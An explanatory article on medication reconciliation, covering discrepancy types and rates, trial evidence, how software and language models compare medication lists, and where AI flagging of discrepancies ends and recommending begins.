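# Medication reconciliation by AI: flagging discrepancies without resolving them

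## What is medication reconciliation, and what counts as a discrepancy?

Medication reconciliation means comparing lists of one patient's medicines from different sources, then deciding what to do about each difference. Hospitals do it mostly when a patient arrives, moves between wards or goes home. At each of those moments, new staff take over the prescribing and have to work from whatever records they receive, such as those from a family doctor, a pharmacy or another hospital. Those records seldom match for a patient on many medicines.

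*AI-Based Automation for Medication Reconciliation* (Tabja Bortesi, Becerra and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on automating reconciliation, divides the work into three tasks: building a best possible medication history, identifying discrepancies and resolving them. The best possible medication history is the fullest obtainable account of what the patient actually takes, compiled from several sources, including the patient where possible. A discrepancy is any difference between two lists in drug, dose, form, route or frequency, including a medicine that appears on only one list. Resolution is a recorded decision on what the patient should take, made by someone with the authority to make it.

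Different people often do the different tasks. At the two Swiss hospitals in *Effect of Medication Reconciliation at Hospital Admission on 30-Day Returns to Hospital* (Ceschi, Noseda et al., 2021), a pharmacy assistant built the medication history from scratch, using at least two sources and interviewing the patient or a carer where possible. A clinical pharmacist then compared that history with the home medicines the admitting doctor had recorded, and took the unclear differences back to the doctor. Doctors decided what to change. The process took a median of 55 minutes per patient, including 15 for the interview. The rest was spent finding and checking sources, assessing the discrepancies and telling the doctor about them.

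Ideally, staff take the medication history before the hospital's first orders, but they usually take it after. In *Pharmacist-led medication reconciliation at patient discharge* (2022), staff did the admission reconciliation after the doctor had written the orders in 97.9% of cases, and finished it a median of one day after admission. An Australian comparison, *Evaluating medication discrepancies and harm* (2025), found that only 14 of 120 patients in usual care had a pharmacist-led history before anyone prescribed. So whoever finds a discrepancy is typically asking a doctor to change an order already in force, and the patient may already have missed doses or taken wrong ones.

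In the United States, the Joint Commission's *National Performance Goals* (2025) have applied to the hospitals it accredits since January 2026. They require a good-faith effort to list a patient's current medicines at admission, and they require a qualified person to compare that list with the hospital's orders "in order to identify and resolve discrepancies". In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE)'s *Recommendations* ask for a trained and competent health professional to reconcile medicines within 24 hours of admission, or sooner if clinically necessary, and again at transfer and discharge as needed. After discharge, the general practitioner should reconcile the list within a week of receiving the hospital's information and before issuing any new supply.

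### What each source records

Much of the difficulty arises because the lists record different events. A GP record shows what the practice has prescribed, and an entry can stay there long after the patient has stopped taking the medicine. A pharmacy's dispensing record shows what somebody collected, when, and how much. It is better evidence of use than a prescription, though the patient may not take what was collected. *A Narrative Review of Medication Optimisation in Older Adults with Polypharmacy* (2026) points out that community pharmacists can also spot over-the-counter products and supplements that no doctor prescribed. However, they may lack the diagnoses and laboratory results that would explain a change.

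Hospital orders record what a doctor has told the ward to give during the stay. They can differ from the home regimen for good reason, because a new illness may need different treatment. The discharge summary records what the hospital intends the patient to take afterwards. The only direct source on what patients actually take is the patients or whoever sets out their tablets, and they may be confused, unwell or unsure of the names. Even so, a careful history can reveal many more medicines than the doctor recorded. In *The Role of the Clinical Pharmacist in Hospital Admission Medication Reconciliation* (2025), pharmacists recorded 334 medicines for 65 newly admitted patients, for whom doctors had recorded 189.

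In *Medication Reconciliation during Transitions of Care Across Institutions*, researchers in Houston measured how much such lists overlap, using 383 hospital discharges of patients whose clinics and hospital had separate electronic health records. Two lists from the same system shared a median of 94% to 100% of their entries. Across systems, the overlap fell to 6% to 7% when matching exact drug products and 29% to 35% when matching only active ingredients. These figures probably exaggerate the contrast, because both hospital lists came from the same discharge summary and so were likely to agree, and some cross-system mismatches were the same drug written in more or less detail. But differences in wording are unlikely to explain why about two thirds of entries didn't match even by ingredient. The discharge summaries also marked some medicines as "changed" without recording what had changed.

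Take an invented patient, aged 78, who comes into hospital after a fall. Three sources are available on the first day.

| Medicine (invented patient) | GP record | Pharmacy record | Admission orders | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bisoprolol, a beta blocker | 5 mg daily | 2.5 mg | 5 mg | Pharmacy dose is half the dose in the other two |
| Furosemide, a diuretic | 40 mg and 20 mg daily | Both strengths | 40 mg | The 20 mg entry is missing from the orders |
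| Apixaban, an anticoagulant | 5 mg twice daily | Last collected four months ago, 28-day supply | None | On the GP record, no recent collection, not ordered |
| Sertraline, an antidepressant | 50 mg daily | Collected | None | On the GP record and collected, not ordered |
| Atorvastatin, a statin | 40 mg daily | None collected for a year | 40 mg | On the GP record and ordered, not collected |

All five medicines differ somewhere, and no two of the three lists agree throughout.

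### Intentional and unintentional discrepancies

A discrepancy is not always an error. Suppose a doctor pauses a diabetes drug because the patient's kidneys are failing, and writes down why. The orders now differ from the GP record, as they should, and this is an intentional, documented discrepancy. If the doctor pauses the drug without recording why, the treatment is just as sound, but a colleague may restart the drug next week because the record is incomplete. Researchers call this an intentional but undocumented discrepancy, and some count it as a documentation error. An unintentional discrepancy is one nobody meant to create, such as a drug left off the orders because the admitting doctor didn't know about it.

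The share of discrepancies that are intentional depends heavily on when the comparison is made. Of the 155 discrepancies that pharmacists found at admission in *The Role of the Clinical Pharmacist in Hospital Admission Medication Reconciliation*, 72% were unintentional and 28% were intentional but undocumented. *Medication reconciliation on discharge in a tertiary care Riyadh Hospital*, by contrast, classed 73% of 237 discrepancies as intentional parts of the new treatment plan. This difference is roughly what one would expect, since a hospital stay is supposed to change some prescriptions. A raw count of discrepancies is therefore a poor measure of the number of mistakes.

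Classifying discrepancies as intentional or unintentional is uncertain. In an Australian evaluation, *Impact of Partnered Pharmacist Medication Charting (PPMC) on Medication Discrepancies and Errors* (2023), an expert panel judged 158 discrepancies. The panel members' agreement on intention had a kappa of 0.25, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed no better on how severe the errors were likely to be (0.22). Published error rates depend on judgements like these, so they are less precise than they appear.

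Medication review is a wider task than reconciliation. NICE defines it as "a structured, critical examination of a person's medicines", aimed at agreeing treatment with the patient and reducing problems and waste. If every list shows a frail patient on the same strong sedative at the same dose, reconciliation finds no discrepancy, but a reviewer might well conclude that the patient should stop taking it. The same pharmacist often does both jobs in one visit, and official usage does not entirely separate them. The Joint Commission counts contraindications as discrepancies, although a drug can be contraindicated even when all the lists match. The two tasks still need different evidence, because reconciliation has to establish what the patient takes and what the prescribers intended, while review requires a clinical judgement about whether the treatment is right.

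### How often discrepancies occur, and how many could do harm

Published discrepancy rates vary widely, so a single figure means little without the definition used to produce it. In the literature cited in *Medication Reconciliation as Part of Admission Management* (2024), the share of patients with at least one discrepancy mostly falls between 8% and 70%. The range is wide partly because some researchers count only certain drugs or certain kinds of difference. Emadi, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Medication Management Strategies at Hospital Admission*, state that up to 70% of admission lists contain errors, 59% of them potentially harmful.

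Older patients and those with long medication lists have more discrepancies. Ceschi and colleagues enrolled patients who were at least 85, took more than ten medicines, or both. Among those who received reconciliation, 96% had at least one discrepancy, with a median of six per patient. Omission was the most common type, as it is in most studies.

*Unintended medication discrepancies across key stages of the in-hospital medication process* (2026) covers a more ordinary cross-section of 215 patients on seven wards of one hospital. The researchers found 449 unintentional discrepancies, a median of one per patient. Judging what could happen, they rated 32% as potentially severe and 35% as of medium relevance. They also linked 18% of the admission discrepancies to actual changes in blood pressure, oxygen saturation or blood sugar, though a retrospective study cannot establish that the discrepancies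 caused those changes.

The same researchers found that 104 of the 206 unintentional discrepancies that arose at admission were still in the discharge letter. *REAMINAS* (2026), a study of emergency department admissions, raises the concern that GPs will copy such entries into the long-term medication plan. The next hospital to admit the patient would then find the error in the GP record, where it would look like established treatment.

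Many errors also reach the patient before anyone catches them. *Causes and types of voluntarily reported unintentional medication discrepancies in care transitions* (2026) analysed voluntary incident reports, 599 of which recorded whether the error had reached the patient. In 444 of those, it had. Staff probably report errors that reach patients more readily than ones they catch, so the true share is likely lower.

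### Does reconciliation improve outcomes?

Trials give only weak support for the idea that reconciliation prevents much harm. In 2018 Redmond and colleagues pooled 25 randomised trials with 6,995 participants for Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews medical evidence. According to Cochrane's *What interventions improve the accuracy and continuity of medication lists*, patients who received reconciliation were about half as likely to have at least one discrepancy (risk ratio 0.53, 95% confidence interval 0.42 to 0.67). But the reviewers called this effect uncertain because they rated the evidence as very low certainty.

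Their results for harm were weaker still. For preventable adverse drug events, meaning injuries from medicines that better care would have avoided, the risk ratio was 0.37 (interval 0.09 to 1.57), which is compatible with anything from a 91% reduction to a 57% increase. The reviewers found no reduction in adverse drug events overall (risk ratio 1.09, interval 0.91 to 1.30). They concluded from moderate-certainty evidence that reconciliation probably made little or no difference to unplanned readmissions.

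A meta-analysis from the same year reached a more favourable conclusion. In *The impact of pharmacists-led medicines reconciliation on healthcare outcomes in secondary care*, Cheema, Alhomoud and colleagues (2018) pooled 18 trials and found a similar fall in discrepancies (risk ratio 0.58), which they called important. Their estimate for health care use was 0.78, with an interval from 0.61 to 1.00. Cochrane's estimate for emergency visits and readmissions combined was also 0.78, with a wider interval from 0.50 to 1.22. The two teams therefore disagree less about the size of the effect than about how far to trust it.

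Larger trials have not shown a clear benefit from reconciliation. In the Swiss trial, 39.3% of patients whose medicines were reconciled returned to hospital unplanned within 30 days, against 39.5% of the control group. The comparison is flawed because it left out 496 of the 1,362 patients allocated to reconciliation, who never received it. The remaining 866 were more often both very old and on many medicines than the control group (29% against 17%), which could have hidden a small benefit.

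Pevnick, Kennelty and colleagues (2026), in *Pharmacist-Led Discharge Care to Reduce Postdischarge Health Care Utilization*, randomised 6,478 hospitalisations at two American centres. Pharmacists gave half the patients a medication review, discharge reconciliation, education and follow-up calls. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Putting pharmacists in charge of medication management as patients leave the hospital* (2026) reports that, among patients in traditional Medicare, 25.6% of those given this care had unplanned hospital use within 30 days, against 26.4% of those given usual care, a difference that chance could easily explain. Both groups were meant to have reconciliation at admission, so the trial tested what extra pharmacist work at discharge adds and cannot show that admission reconciliation is useless.

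In the subgroup of patients with low scores for medication adherence and literacy, unplanned hospital use was less common in the intervention group (18.3%) than in usual care (28.8%). But staff had failed to record the score for 27% of usual-care patients and only 14% of the intervention group, so the low scorers in the two groups may have differed from the start.

The later synthesis by Emadi and colleagues covers 19 randomised trials of strategies used at admission. Reconciliation alone had limited effect on medication errors and adverse drug events. It worked better when combined with other measures, and the most promising strategy was partnered charting, in which a pharmacist and a doctor write the admission medication chart together. None of the strategies significantly changed readmissions, emergency visits, deaths or length of stay.

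## How does software compare two medication lists?

Two records rarely describe a medicine in the same words, so a program has to put every entry into a standard form before it can compare anything. For any two lists, the procedure runs roughly as follows:

1. Retrieve both lists, keeping the source and date of each entry.
2. Extract the drug, strength, dose, route and frequency, from separate fields where the record has them and from free text where it doesn't.
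3. Map each drug name to a standard code, and each code to its active ingredients.
4. Convert each instruction to a total daily dose.
5. Group the entries in each list by ingredient and route, add up the doses in each group, and pair the groups across the two lists.
6. Report each pair as matched or different, and report any group without a partner as present in one list only.

These steps can show that two lists differ, but not which of them is right.

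### From raw entries to daily doses

Many tools require users to retrieve the medication lists themselves. The systematic review *Electronic Medication Reconciliation Tools Aimed at Healthcare Professionals to Support Medication Reconciliation* (2023) identified only four tools that fetched lists automatically and a fifth that offered this as an alternative to typing them in.

Someone must also decide how far back automatic retrieval should look. In a Quebec trial, *Effect of an Electronic Medication Reconciliation Intervention on Adverse Drug Events*, the software fetched dispensing records from the provincial health insurer and listed everything pharmacies had supplied in the previous three months. The researchers chose that window to allow for patients who don't take every dose, and the clinical team then checked the list with the patient. The invented patient last collected apixaban four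 months ago, so a three-month window would leave it off the pharmacy list. The reviewer would then see apixaban on the GP record with no matching supply, but not the date of the last collection, which is useful evidence.

Extraction is easy when a record has separate fields for dose and frequency, and much harder when a doctor has typed them into a note. Li, Spooner and colleagues (2015), in *An end-to-end hybrid algorithm for automated medication discrepancy detection*, built one of the few complete systems for comparing notes with prescriptions. They used the records of 271 children with complex illnesses at a hospital in Cincinnati. A statistical model picked out drug names and details from the notes, and a simple rule attached each detail to the nearest drug name. The researchers scored each step with the F-value, or F1, which combines precision (the share of reported items that are correct)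 with recall (the share of true items that the program finds). A perfect score is 100%, or 1. The model scored 93.3% at picking out names and details, and the nearest-name rule scored 99.1% when given correct names and details.

To code drugs, American programs generally use RxNorm, the National Library of Medicine's drug vocabulary. British ones use the NHS Dictionary of medicines and devices (dm+d). In either, a brand name such as Cardicor and the generic name bisoprolol should lead to the same ingredient.

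Matching drug names to a standard vocabulary works very well on structured data. In *Medication data harmonization and utilization patterns during pregnancy* (2026), researchers matched 99.7% of the ingredient names from three American data sources to RxNorm ingredients. Clinic notes are less tidy. In *Characterizing Treatment-Context Medication Evidence Across Clinic Notes and Structured EHR Medication History*, Jiang, Ni and colleagues (2026) found that simple text matching gave the right standard name for 81% of medication mentions. Cleaning up spelling and punctuation raised this to 87%, and a hand-built list of aliases raised it to 94%. Public synonym tables alone reached only 74%, so a hospital probably needs its own list of the ways its doctors write drug names.

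Converting doses takes only simple arithmetic, since one 5 mg tablet twice a day makes 10 mg, but reading the instruction is difficult. The Cincinnati notes listed the muscle relaxant baclofen as a 5 mg tablet twice a day, as one 5 mg tablet at 6 am and another at 2 pm, and as a 10 mg tablet. All three meant the same amount, but the program did not match the first two with the prescription. It also did not recognise that a dose in the morning and a dose in the evening meant "twice a day".

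Some programs compare doses but not frequency, so they would report methotrexate 10 mg weekly and 10 mg daily as a match. Patients with arthritis take the drug once a week, and taking it daily by mistake can kill them.

### Running the comparison on two medicines

Suppose the invented patient's GP record lists bisoprolol as one 5 mg tablet a day, and the pharmacy label lists it as one 2.5 mg tablet a day. The program matches both names to the same ingredient, calculates daily doses of 5 mg and 2.5 mg, and reports a difference. If the labelled dose were two 2.5 mg tablets a day, the total would be 5 mg and the program would be right to report a match, even though the tablet strengths differ.

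The program needs to add up the doses of each drug within a list. For furosemide, the GP record has a 40 mg tablet and a 20 mg tablet, both daily, while the hospital has ordered only the 40 mg. A program that only looks for repeated ingredients reports the two GP entries as a duplicate, which could lead someone to delete one of them. A program that adds the doses reports a daily total of 60 mg in the GP record and 40 mg in the hospital order.

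| Matching rule | Bisoprolol, GP record against pharmacy | Furosemide, GP record against hospital orders |
|---|---|---|
| Same ingredient | Match | Match, with a duplicate warning on the GP record |
| Same product and strength | No match: one unpaired entry on each list | 40 mg matches; 20 mg on the GP record only |
| Same ingredient and total daily dose | 5 mg against 2.5 mg | 60 mg against 40 mg |

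Adding doses gives the right total only if the patient is supposed to take both tablets. If the GP had raised the dose from 20 mg to 40 mg and forgotten to remove the old entry, the intended dose would be 40 mg and the total of 60 mg would be wrong. Real lists contain repeats of this kind. *Medication Reconciliation during Transitions of Care Across Institutions* describes a list with one entry for lisinopril 10 mg and another that gives only the name. A program should therefore show the separate entries beside the total, so the reviewer can see where the 60 mg came from.

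### False matches and false mismatches

The software can make two kinds of error when it compares entries. A false match pairs entries that differ, which hides a discrepancy, while a false mismatch flags entries that mean the same thing. A reviewer can usually clear up a false mismatch, but nobody has a reason to look at a false match. This is a good argument for strict matching, at least until there are more false flags than reviewers can read.

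The results can depend heavily on how strictly the software defines a match. Jiang and colleagues compared 27,552 mentions of medicines in clinic notes with the structured medication history in the same patients' records. When they required the same standard name at the same visit, 16.7% of the mentions had a match. When they also accepted the same ingredient or broad class of drug, within 30 days before or after, 90.2% had a match.

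Neither figure measures how often the two sources agreed. The strict rule rejects an entry recorded a week later, and the loose rule can pair two different drugs from one class. At the same visit, 38% of all mentions matched only by class. The list of mentions was also rough, since a language model had proposed most of it. An audit of 1,000 entries judged only 582 to be valid mentions that the software had located correctly in the text.

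In the Cincinnati study, false matches accounted for about a quarter of the 397 discrepancies that the program missed. For example, it paired prednisolone with methylprednisolone, and oral diazepam with rectal diazepam. Most of the other misses happened earlier, at extraction. In 68% of cases, the program did not pick the drug out of the note, often because of an abbreviation or a misspelling. One doctor had written "abx", for antibiotics, where the prescription listed amoxicillin with clavulanate. One of the human annotators also had trouble with entries like that.

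The complete program scored 91.5% on medicines that matched but only 68.2% on medicines that differed. This is partly because only 7.5% of the annotated items differed, so even a small error rate among the rest produced many false reports. The program did worse still on details such as frequency, where its precision was 25%, so three out of four reported differences were not real. High overall accuracy can therefore hide poor performance on the discrepancies that reviewers need to find.

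### Entries that are hard to compare

Combination products contain more than one drug, so they don't match single-drug products one to one. The Houston program split them into their component drugs, so it could match a tablet of lisinopril with hydrochlorothiazide to two separate tablets on another list. A program that doesn't split them may accept a partial match. The Cincinnati program sometimes matched albuterol, an asthma drug, to a product containing both albuterol and ipratropium, and so missed that one list lacked ipratropium.

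When a drug is tapered, the daily dose depends on the date. If a patient starts prednisolone at 30 mg and drops by 5 mg each week, the program needs the start date and the whole schedule to work out the dose on each list for the same day. If a record contains only "reducing course", the program can't do this and should report that it could not compare the dose.

Medicines that patients take as needed create a similar problem, because two people can describe the same use differently. Bosch-Lenders, Stoffers and colleagues (2026), in *Discrepancies in prescribed medications*, compared what 751 older Dutch patients reported at home with the lists of their GPs and pharmacists, using data from 2010 to 2012. About 30% of the prescribed medicines had no fixed dose or frequency. The researchers compared these by name only, because they thought that comparing doses would exaggerate the number of discrepancies.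 Even so, 38% of them differed somewhere between the three sources, compared with 16% of the rest. The sources therefore often disagree about whether the patient has an as-needed medicine at all, which is a more basic problem than an unclear dose.

In the same study, 457 of the patients also took at least one non-prescription medicine. The researchers learned about these from the patients, because the lists from GPs and pharmacists covered prescribed medicines. A program that compares only professional records will miss such medicines. If it also includes the patient's own list, it will tend to report each of them as appearing on only one list, which is correct but may be of little use for a vitamin tablet.

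### What happened with real records from two institutions

The Houston researchers counted discrepancies by adding the number of medicines on each list, then subtracting twice the number that appear on both. If one list has aspirin, lisinopril and gabapentin, and the other has lisinopril, gabapentin and tadalafil, the result is 3 + 3 − 4 = 2.

The count depends on what qualifies as the same medicine. If the software compares ingredients, the invented patient's GP record has five medicines and the hospital orders have three, all of them also on the GP record. The formula gives 5 + 3 − 6 = 2, for the missing apixaban and sertraline, and the comparison misses the furosemide shortfall. If the software compares exact products, the GP record has six entries and the formula gives 3, because the missing 20 mg furosemide tablet now counts. But comparing exact products also produces false mismatches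 whenever two institutions stock different versions of one drug, which partly explains why the Houston lists overlapped so much less by product than by ingredient.

To check the program, a clinician rebuilt the lists by hand for a sample of discharges containing 455 medication records, without seeing the automated results. The two versions disagreed on 42 records, or 9.2%. Twenty of those concerned supplies such as lancets and test strips, which have no RxNorm identifier. In 16 the software had misread the text, and in three the clinician had made the mistake. This error rate seems tolerable for a program that helped community health workers and case managers choose patients for a nurse to follow up. Comparing the lists by hand had taken an estimated 10 to 20 minutes per patient. The same rate would be much more worrying in a program that changed prescriptions.

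### Fixed rules and language models

The Houston group had earlier tried to automate more of the work with fixed rules. Bozzo Silva, in *Automated Medication Reconciliation and Complexity of Care Transitions*, tested a rule-based algorithm on 94 care transitions. The algorithm reconciled an average of 23.4% of the medicines it could potentially have reconciled, leaving most of the list for a person to sort out.

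*Twinlist* (Plaisant, Chao and colleagues, 2013) describes a prototype interface of the same name that used the same line of work to arrange the lists for a clinician. Its rules first sort the medicines into three groups. Identical medicines have the same name, dose, route and form on both lists, unique ones appear on only one list, and similar ones are equivalent but differ in some detail, such as brand name or dose. The screen puts identical medicines in the middle and unique ones at the sides, and it lines up similar ones in rows with the differences in yellow. The clinician must accept or reject every medicine before the sign-off button unlocks.

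When a clinician accepts one of two similar medicines in Twinlist, the software automatically deselects the other, although the clinician can reverse this. That makes sense for a brand name and its generic equivalent, but it would be wrong for two strengths of furosemide that the patient should take together.

In *Novel user interface design for medication reconciliation* (2015), twenty clinicians each worked through two cases in Twinlist and two in a control interface. They were 18% faster with Twinlist and made 12 serious errors, compared with 31 in the control. Since the clinicians still decided about every medicine, the improvement presumably came from how the screen presented the differences. The sample was small, but the large gap in errors suggests that a comparison tool can be useful without recommending what the patient should take.

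A large language model might better handle wording that no rule covers, such as a taper in a discharge letter. So far, though, researchers have mostly used AI for extraction. Tabja Bortesi and colleagues searched the literature up to June 2024 and found 94 studies of AI for reconciliation tasks. Only two, including the Cincinnati study, used AI to compare lists, and none used it to resolve discrepancies.

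More recent work with language models has also concentrated on extraction. *Serialisation Strategy Matters* (Pator, 2026) tested whether serialisation, the way a patient's structured record is written out as text, affects how well a model lists the active medicines. The study used the records of 200 synthetic patients in FHIR, a standard format for exchanging health data. Pator wrote out each record in four ways (raw code, a table, plain sentences and a timeline) and gave every version to five open models, making 4,000 runs. An answer counted only if it reproduced the medicine's name exactly as it appeared in the record.

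The largest model, Llama-3.3-70B, reached an F1 of 0.9956 on the raw code but only 0.8742 on the timeline. Smaller models did best with plain sentences. Mistral-7B scored 0.72 on the raw code and 0.91 on the plain sentences. The plain-sentence version listed the current medicines under a heading that labeled them active, which made the task easier. A fifth model, which its developers had trained further on medical papers, produced no usable output in any format.

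The models omitted medicines more often than they invented them. Average precision was higher than average recall in 15 of the 20 combinations of model and format, and equal to it in the other five. A reviewer would mainly need to look for missing medicines, which is harder than checking the ones listed. The small models also failed more often when patients took more than about 7 to 10 medicines. Mistral-7B found 96% of the active medicines for patients who took one, but only 24% for those who took eleven. Llama-3.3-70B stayed close to perfect up to sixteen medicines, the most tested. All five models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer small models may do better.

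This tested extraction from one record, and no model had to compare two lists. It also left out the part of extraction where language models should be most useful, because each entry already carried a status field and Pator defined the correct answer as the entries marked "active". A simple database filter would have scored a perfect 1 on every patient. The results support using ordinary code wherever a record is already structured and keeping the language model for free text.

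Larger tests on real notes should now be easier to run. *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (2026) provides structured medication lists from the discharge summaries of about 300,000 hospital admissions. Researchers can compare these lists with the prescriptions from the same stays.

### Comparing the record with what the patient says

Two recent systems try to include the patient's own account in the comparison. *A conversational artificial intelligence agent for medication reconciliation and review* (2025) describes one of them, AMREC, which questions patients by voice. A small language model breaks each prescription on the existing list into 18 elements. The voice agent then goes through the list with the patient one medicine at a time, corrects anything that doesn't match the patient's account, and asks what else the patient takes. In user testing, the agent could confirm, correct, remove and add medicines.

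The model extracted 98.3% of the elements correctly. Each prescription has 18 elements, so if errors fell at random, only about 73% of prescriptions would be right in every element. The true share is likely higher, because errors probably cluster in the difficult prescriptions. The 98.3% figure also measures only extraction, so it doesn't count doses that patients misremember, which they can do as easily when talking to a machine as to a pharmacist.

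Pugh, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Clinical Discrepancies in Health Coaching Agents*, took a less direct approach. One stage of their system summarises the medical details a patient mentions to a wellness coach, and another compares the summary with the patient's health record. They tested it on 432 real coaching sessions mixed with 243 synthetic ones, each containing a planted discrepancy, and paired the sessions with synthetic records for 26 patients.

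The comparison stage found 84.4% of the planted discrepancies when the researchers supplied correct summaries, but 70.8% when the system wrote its own. For discrepancies involving prescribed medicines, the figures were 89.1% and 77.2%. Ten safety-critical cases were lost because the summary left out the important detail, for example by folding a remark about taking a medicine into a general note on lifestyle without naming the drug. Much of the Cincinnati program's loss also came before the comparison started. It found 82.5% of differing medicines when given correct extractions, but 65.2% when it did the extraction itself.

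The full system found 70.8% of the discrepancies with GPT-4o but 56.4% with the newer GPT-5.4. The newer model wrote more faithful summaries but was more cautious about reporting conflicts. Anyone who runs such a system would need to repeat the tests after each change of model, since a model that is better in general may still flag fewer discrepancies.

Pugh and colleagues' system also differs from the usual chatbot memory, which replaces an older fact with whatever the user said last. Their system keeps the patient's account separate from the clinical record, which it cannot edit. If a patient mentions having stopped a tablet that the record lists as active, the system stores the remark, leaves the entry unchanged, and flags the conflict.

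## Where does flagging end and recommending begin?

Software that finds a difference between two medication lists can stop there, as Pugh and colleagues' system does, or propose what to do about it. A flag reports the difference and shows the evidence without indicating which source is right. A recommendation names the correct entry or an action, such as restarting a drug. Many real outputs fall between the two.

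### Four stages of automation

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work that machines can take over from people into four stages: information acquisition, information analysis, decision selection and action implementation. A machine can do none, some or all of the work at each stage, and one system can automate the stages to different degrees.

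Tabja Bortesi and colleagues applied this model to reconciliation. They classed building the medication history as information acquisition, identifying discrepancies as information analysis, and resolving them as decision selection. Flagging is therefore part of information analysis, while recommending is part of decision selection. Their definition of reconciliation excludes action implementation, such as updating the lists and telling the care team, but other descriptions include some of that work. For example, the last of five steps in the Texas Medical Association's *Use Medication Reconciliation to Prevent Errors* is to communicate the new list to caregivers and the patient.

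The tasks don't fit the stages perfectly. Tabja Bortesi and colleagues acknowledge that whoever builds a history has to make decisions when the sources conflict. The voice agent AMREC corrects and removes entries while it talks to the patient, so it goes through all four stages on the history alone, before anyone looks at the hospital's orders.

An experiment from another field separates the stages more clearly. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) had engineering students supervise a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When something broke, one version of the automated aid displayed only a diagnosis. Another added a list of the actions needed, and a third carried out those actions once the student confirmed. The equivalents on a ward would be software that reports a missing drug, software that advises restarting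 it, and software that enters the order when the doctor clicks "confirm". Only experiments can show how well people catch the software's mistakes in each case.

A practical reason to separate analysis from decision is that a recommendation can be wrong for a particular patient even when the software has every fact right. Anyone can read a GP record and a set of hospital orders and check whether they differ. But whether to restart an anticoagulant after a fall depends partly on how one weighs a stroke against a bleed, and the doctor, the patient and the software's developer may weigh them differently. Parasuraman and colleagues proposed judging automation mainly by its effects on human performance, but they also listed its reliability and the consequences of the decisions that follow. Those consequences are much worse for a wrong order than for an unnecessary flag.

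### Nine outputs, from least to most directive

The invented patient's GP record lists apixaban but the hospital orders do not, and the patient last collected it four months ago. Software could present this in at least nine ways.

| Output | Example for apixaban | Flag or recommendation? |
|---|---|---|
| Both entries side by side | GP record: 5 mg twice daily. Hospital orders: none. Last collected four months ago | Flag |
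| Statement that they differ | "On the GP record, not in the hospital orders" | Flag |
| Severity rank | "High priority: anticoagulant" | Flag, if it ranks only the urgency of checking |
| Label | "Probable omission" | Recommendation |
| Question to the prescriber | "Is the patient meant to be on apixaban at present?" | Flag, if the wording is neutral |
| List of options | "Order, pause, stop, or find out more" | Flag, if the list is complete and nothing is preselected |
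| One recommended action | "Restart apixaban 5 mg twice daily" | Recommendation |
| Pre-filled order | A completed order awaiting the doctor's signature | Recommendation |
| Automatic change | The software adds apixaban to the active orders | A decision already carried out |

The order is only approximate. A neutral question is less suggestive than the label "probable omission", but it comes later in the table because the prescriber has to answer it and can ignore the label.

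Two tests distinguish flags from recommendations in most of these outputs. First, a flag is still correct if the difference turns out to be intentional. "On the GP record, not in the hospital orders" is true whatever the doctor meant, but "probable omission" would be wrong if the doctor had left apixaban off on purpose. Second, a flag is displayed so that every answer is equally easy to give. An output that fails either test contains a recommendation, even if it's unwritten.

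### The hard cases

A severity rank helps reviewers choose what to check first. *A Prediction Model to Identify Clinically Relevant Medication Discrepancies* (Van De Sijpe, Gijsen and colleagues, 2024) describes similar software for ranking patients. It estimates which patients in an emergency department are at risk of a clinically relevant discrepancy, so that staff can start with them. Ranking patients or discrepancies is still flagging as long as it only guides how reviewers spend their time. For example, a discrepancy involving an anticoagulant can reasonably go to the top of the queue whichever medication list is right.

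Ranking discrepancies becomes a problem when the rank depends on a guess about the right answer. A missing apixaban order might rank high because the patient could have a stroke without the drug, but ordering it for someone who should no longer take it could cause a serious bleed. A score that counts only the stroke risk favours restarting the drug. Removing low-ranked discrepancies from the screen is also, in effect, a decision to leave the current orders unchanged.

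"Probable omission" is harder to classify. It resembles a diagnosis, which would put it in the analysis stage with the simplest of the space-capsule aids. But a diagnosis often leaves several treatments open, whereas the obvious remedy for a doctor who accepts that a drug was left off by mistake is to order it. Tabja Bortesi and colleagues treat judging whether a discrepancy is intentional as part of resolving it, which seems right. The label would probably be correct for sertraline, which the patient has been collecting. It would be much less certain for apixaban because of the four-month gap, but the reviewer would see the same label for both drugs.

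A question can also suggest an answer. "Did you forget to order apixaban?" invites the doctor to say yes and order it. Hospital staff who code medical records have long had this problem when they ask doctors to clarify an entry. Two American professional associations, AHIMA and ACDIS, publish a standard for such requests, *Guidelines for Achieving a Compliant Query Practice* (2026). A procedure at Canberra Health Services in Australia calls for "clear, ethical, and non-leading" queries. Software that writes questions to prescribers could follow the same rule.

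A pre-ticked box turns a list of options into a recommendation, because the ticked option stands unless the doctor notices it and changes it. In one respect this is worse than written advice, since a tick comes with no reasons that the doctor could examine.

A "resume" button beside a single medicine has a similar effect if it is the only button there. If "stop" and "find out more" appear next to it at the same size, it is one option among several. American accreditors already forbid the written equivalent of a button that resumes every home medicine at once. The Joint Commission's *Cancelling and Rewriting Orders Following a Procedure or Transition of Care* prohibits summary or "blanket" orders for resuming medication. *Standard 25.02.03* from ACHC, another hospital accreditor, lists "Resume all home medications" among the entries that a practitioner may not write. Even if the button created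 a separate order for each drug, the doctor would still have made one decision about all of them. For the invented patient, that decision would restart apixaban along with everything else on the GP record.

Software, even without AI, can also settle a discrepancy when nobody responds to it. HMH Maestro's *Changes to Medication Reconciliation in the Absence of a Specific Order* (2021), a notice to hospital clinicians, announced a new setting in the Epic record system. The setting changed what happened to certain orders from around the time of surgery if nobody reconciled them when the patient moved to another level of care. Whether such orders continue or lapse, the outcome is automatic and no clinician has chosen it.

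*Reconcile every medication list*, an AI agent template from Corti, a company that sells AI for health care, has several of these problems. According to its page, the agent flags conflicts and "does not pick the correct list itself". The instructions forbid the agent to recommend dose changes or to reconcile by "best guess". But they also require it to sort medicines under the headings Continue, Start, Stop, Change and Needs Clarification, and they define "Stop" as a medicine that is on the home list but not on the discharge list.

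If the doctor forgets to put sertraline on the discharge list, the agent would label it "Stop". That describes the list accurately, but a nurse who took it as an instruction would tell the patient to stop taking an antidepressant that nobody meant to stop. Apixaban would be labeled "Needs Clarification" instead, because the instructions require that label for high-risk medicines that are missing without explanation, and the high-risk list includes anticoagulants but not antidepressants. The rules also overlap, since a furosemide dose that differs between the home and discharge lists fits both "Change" and "Needs Clarification".

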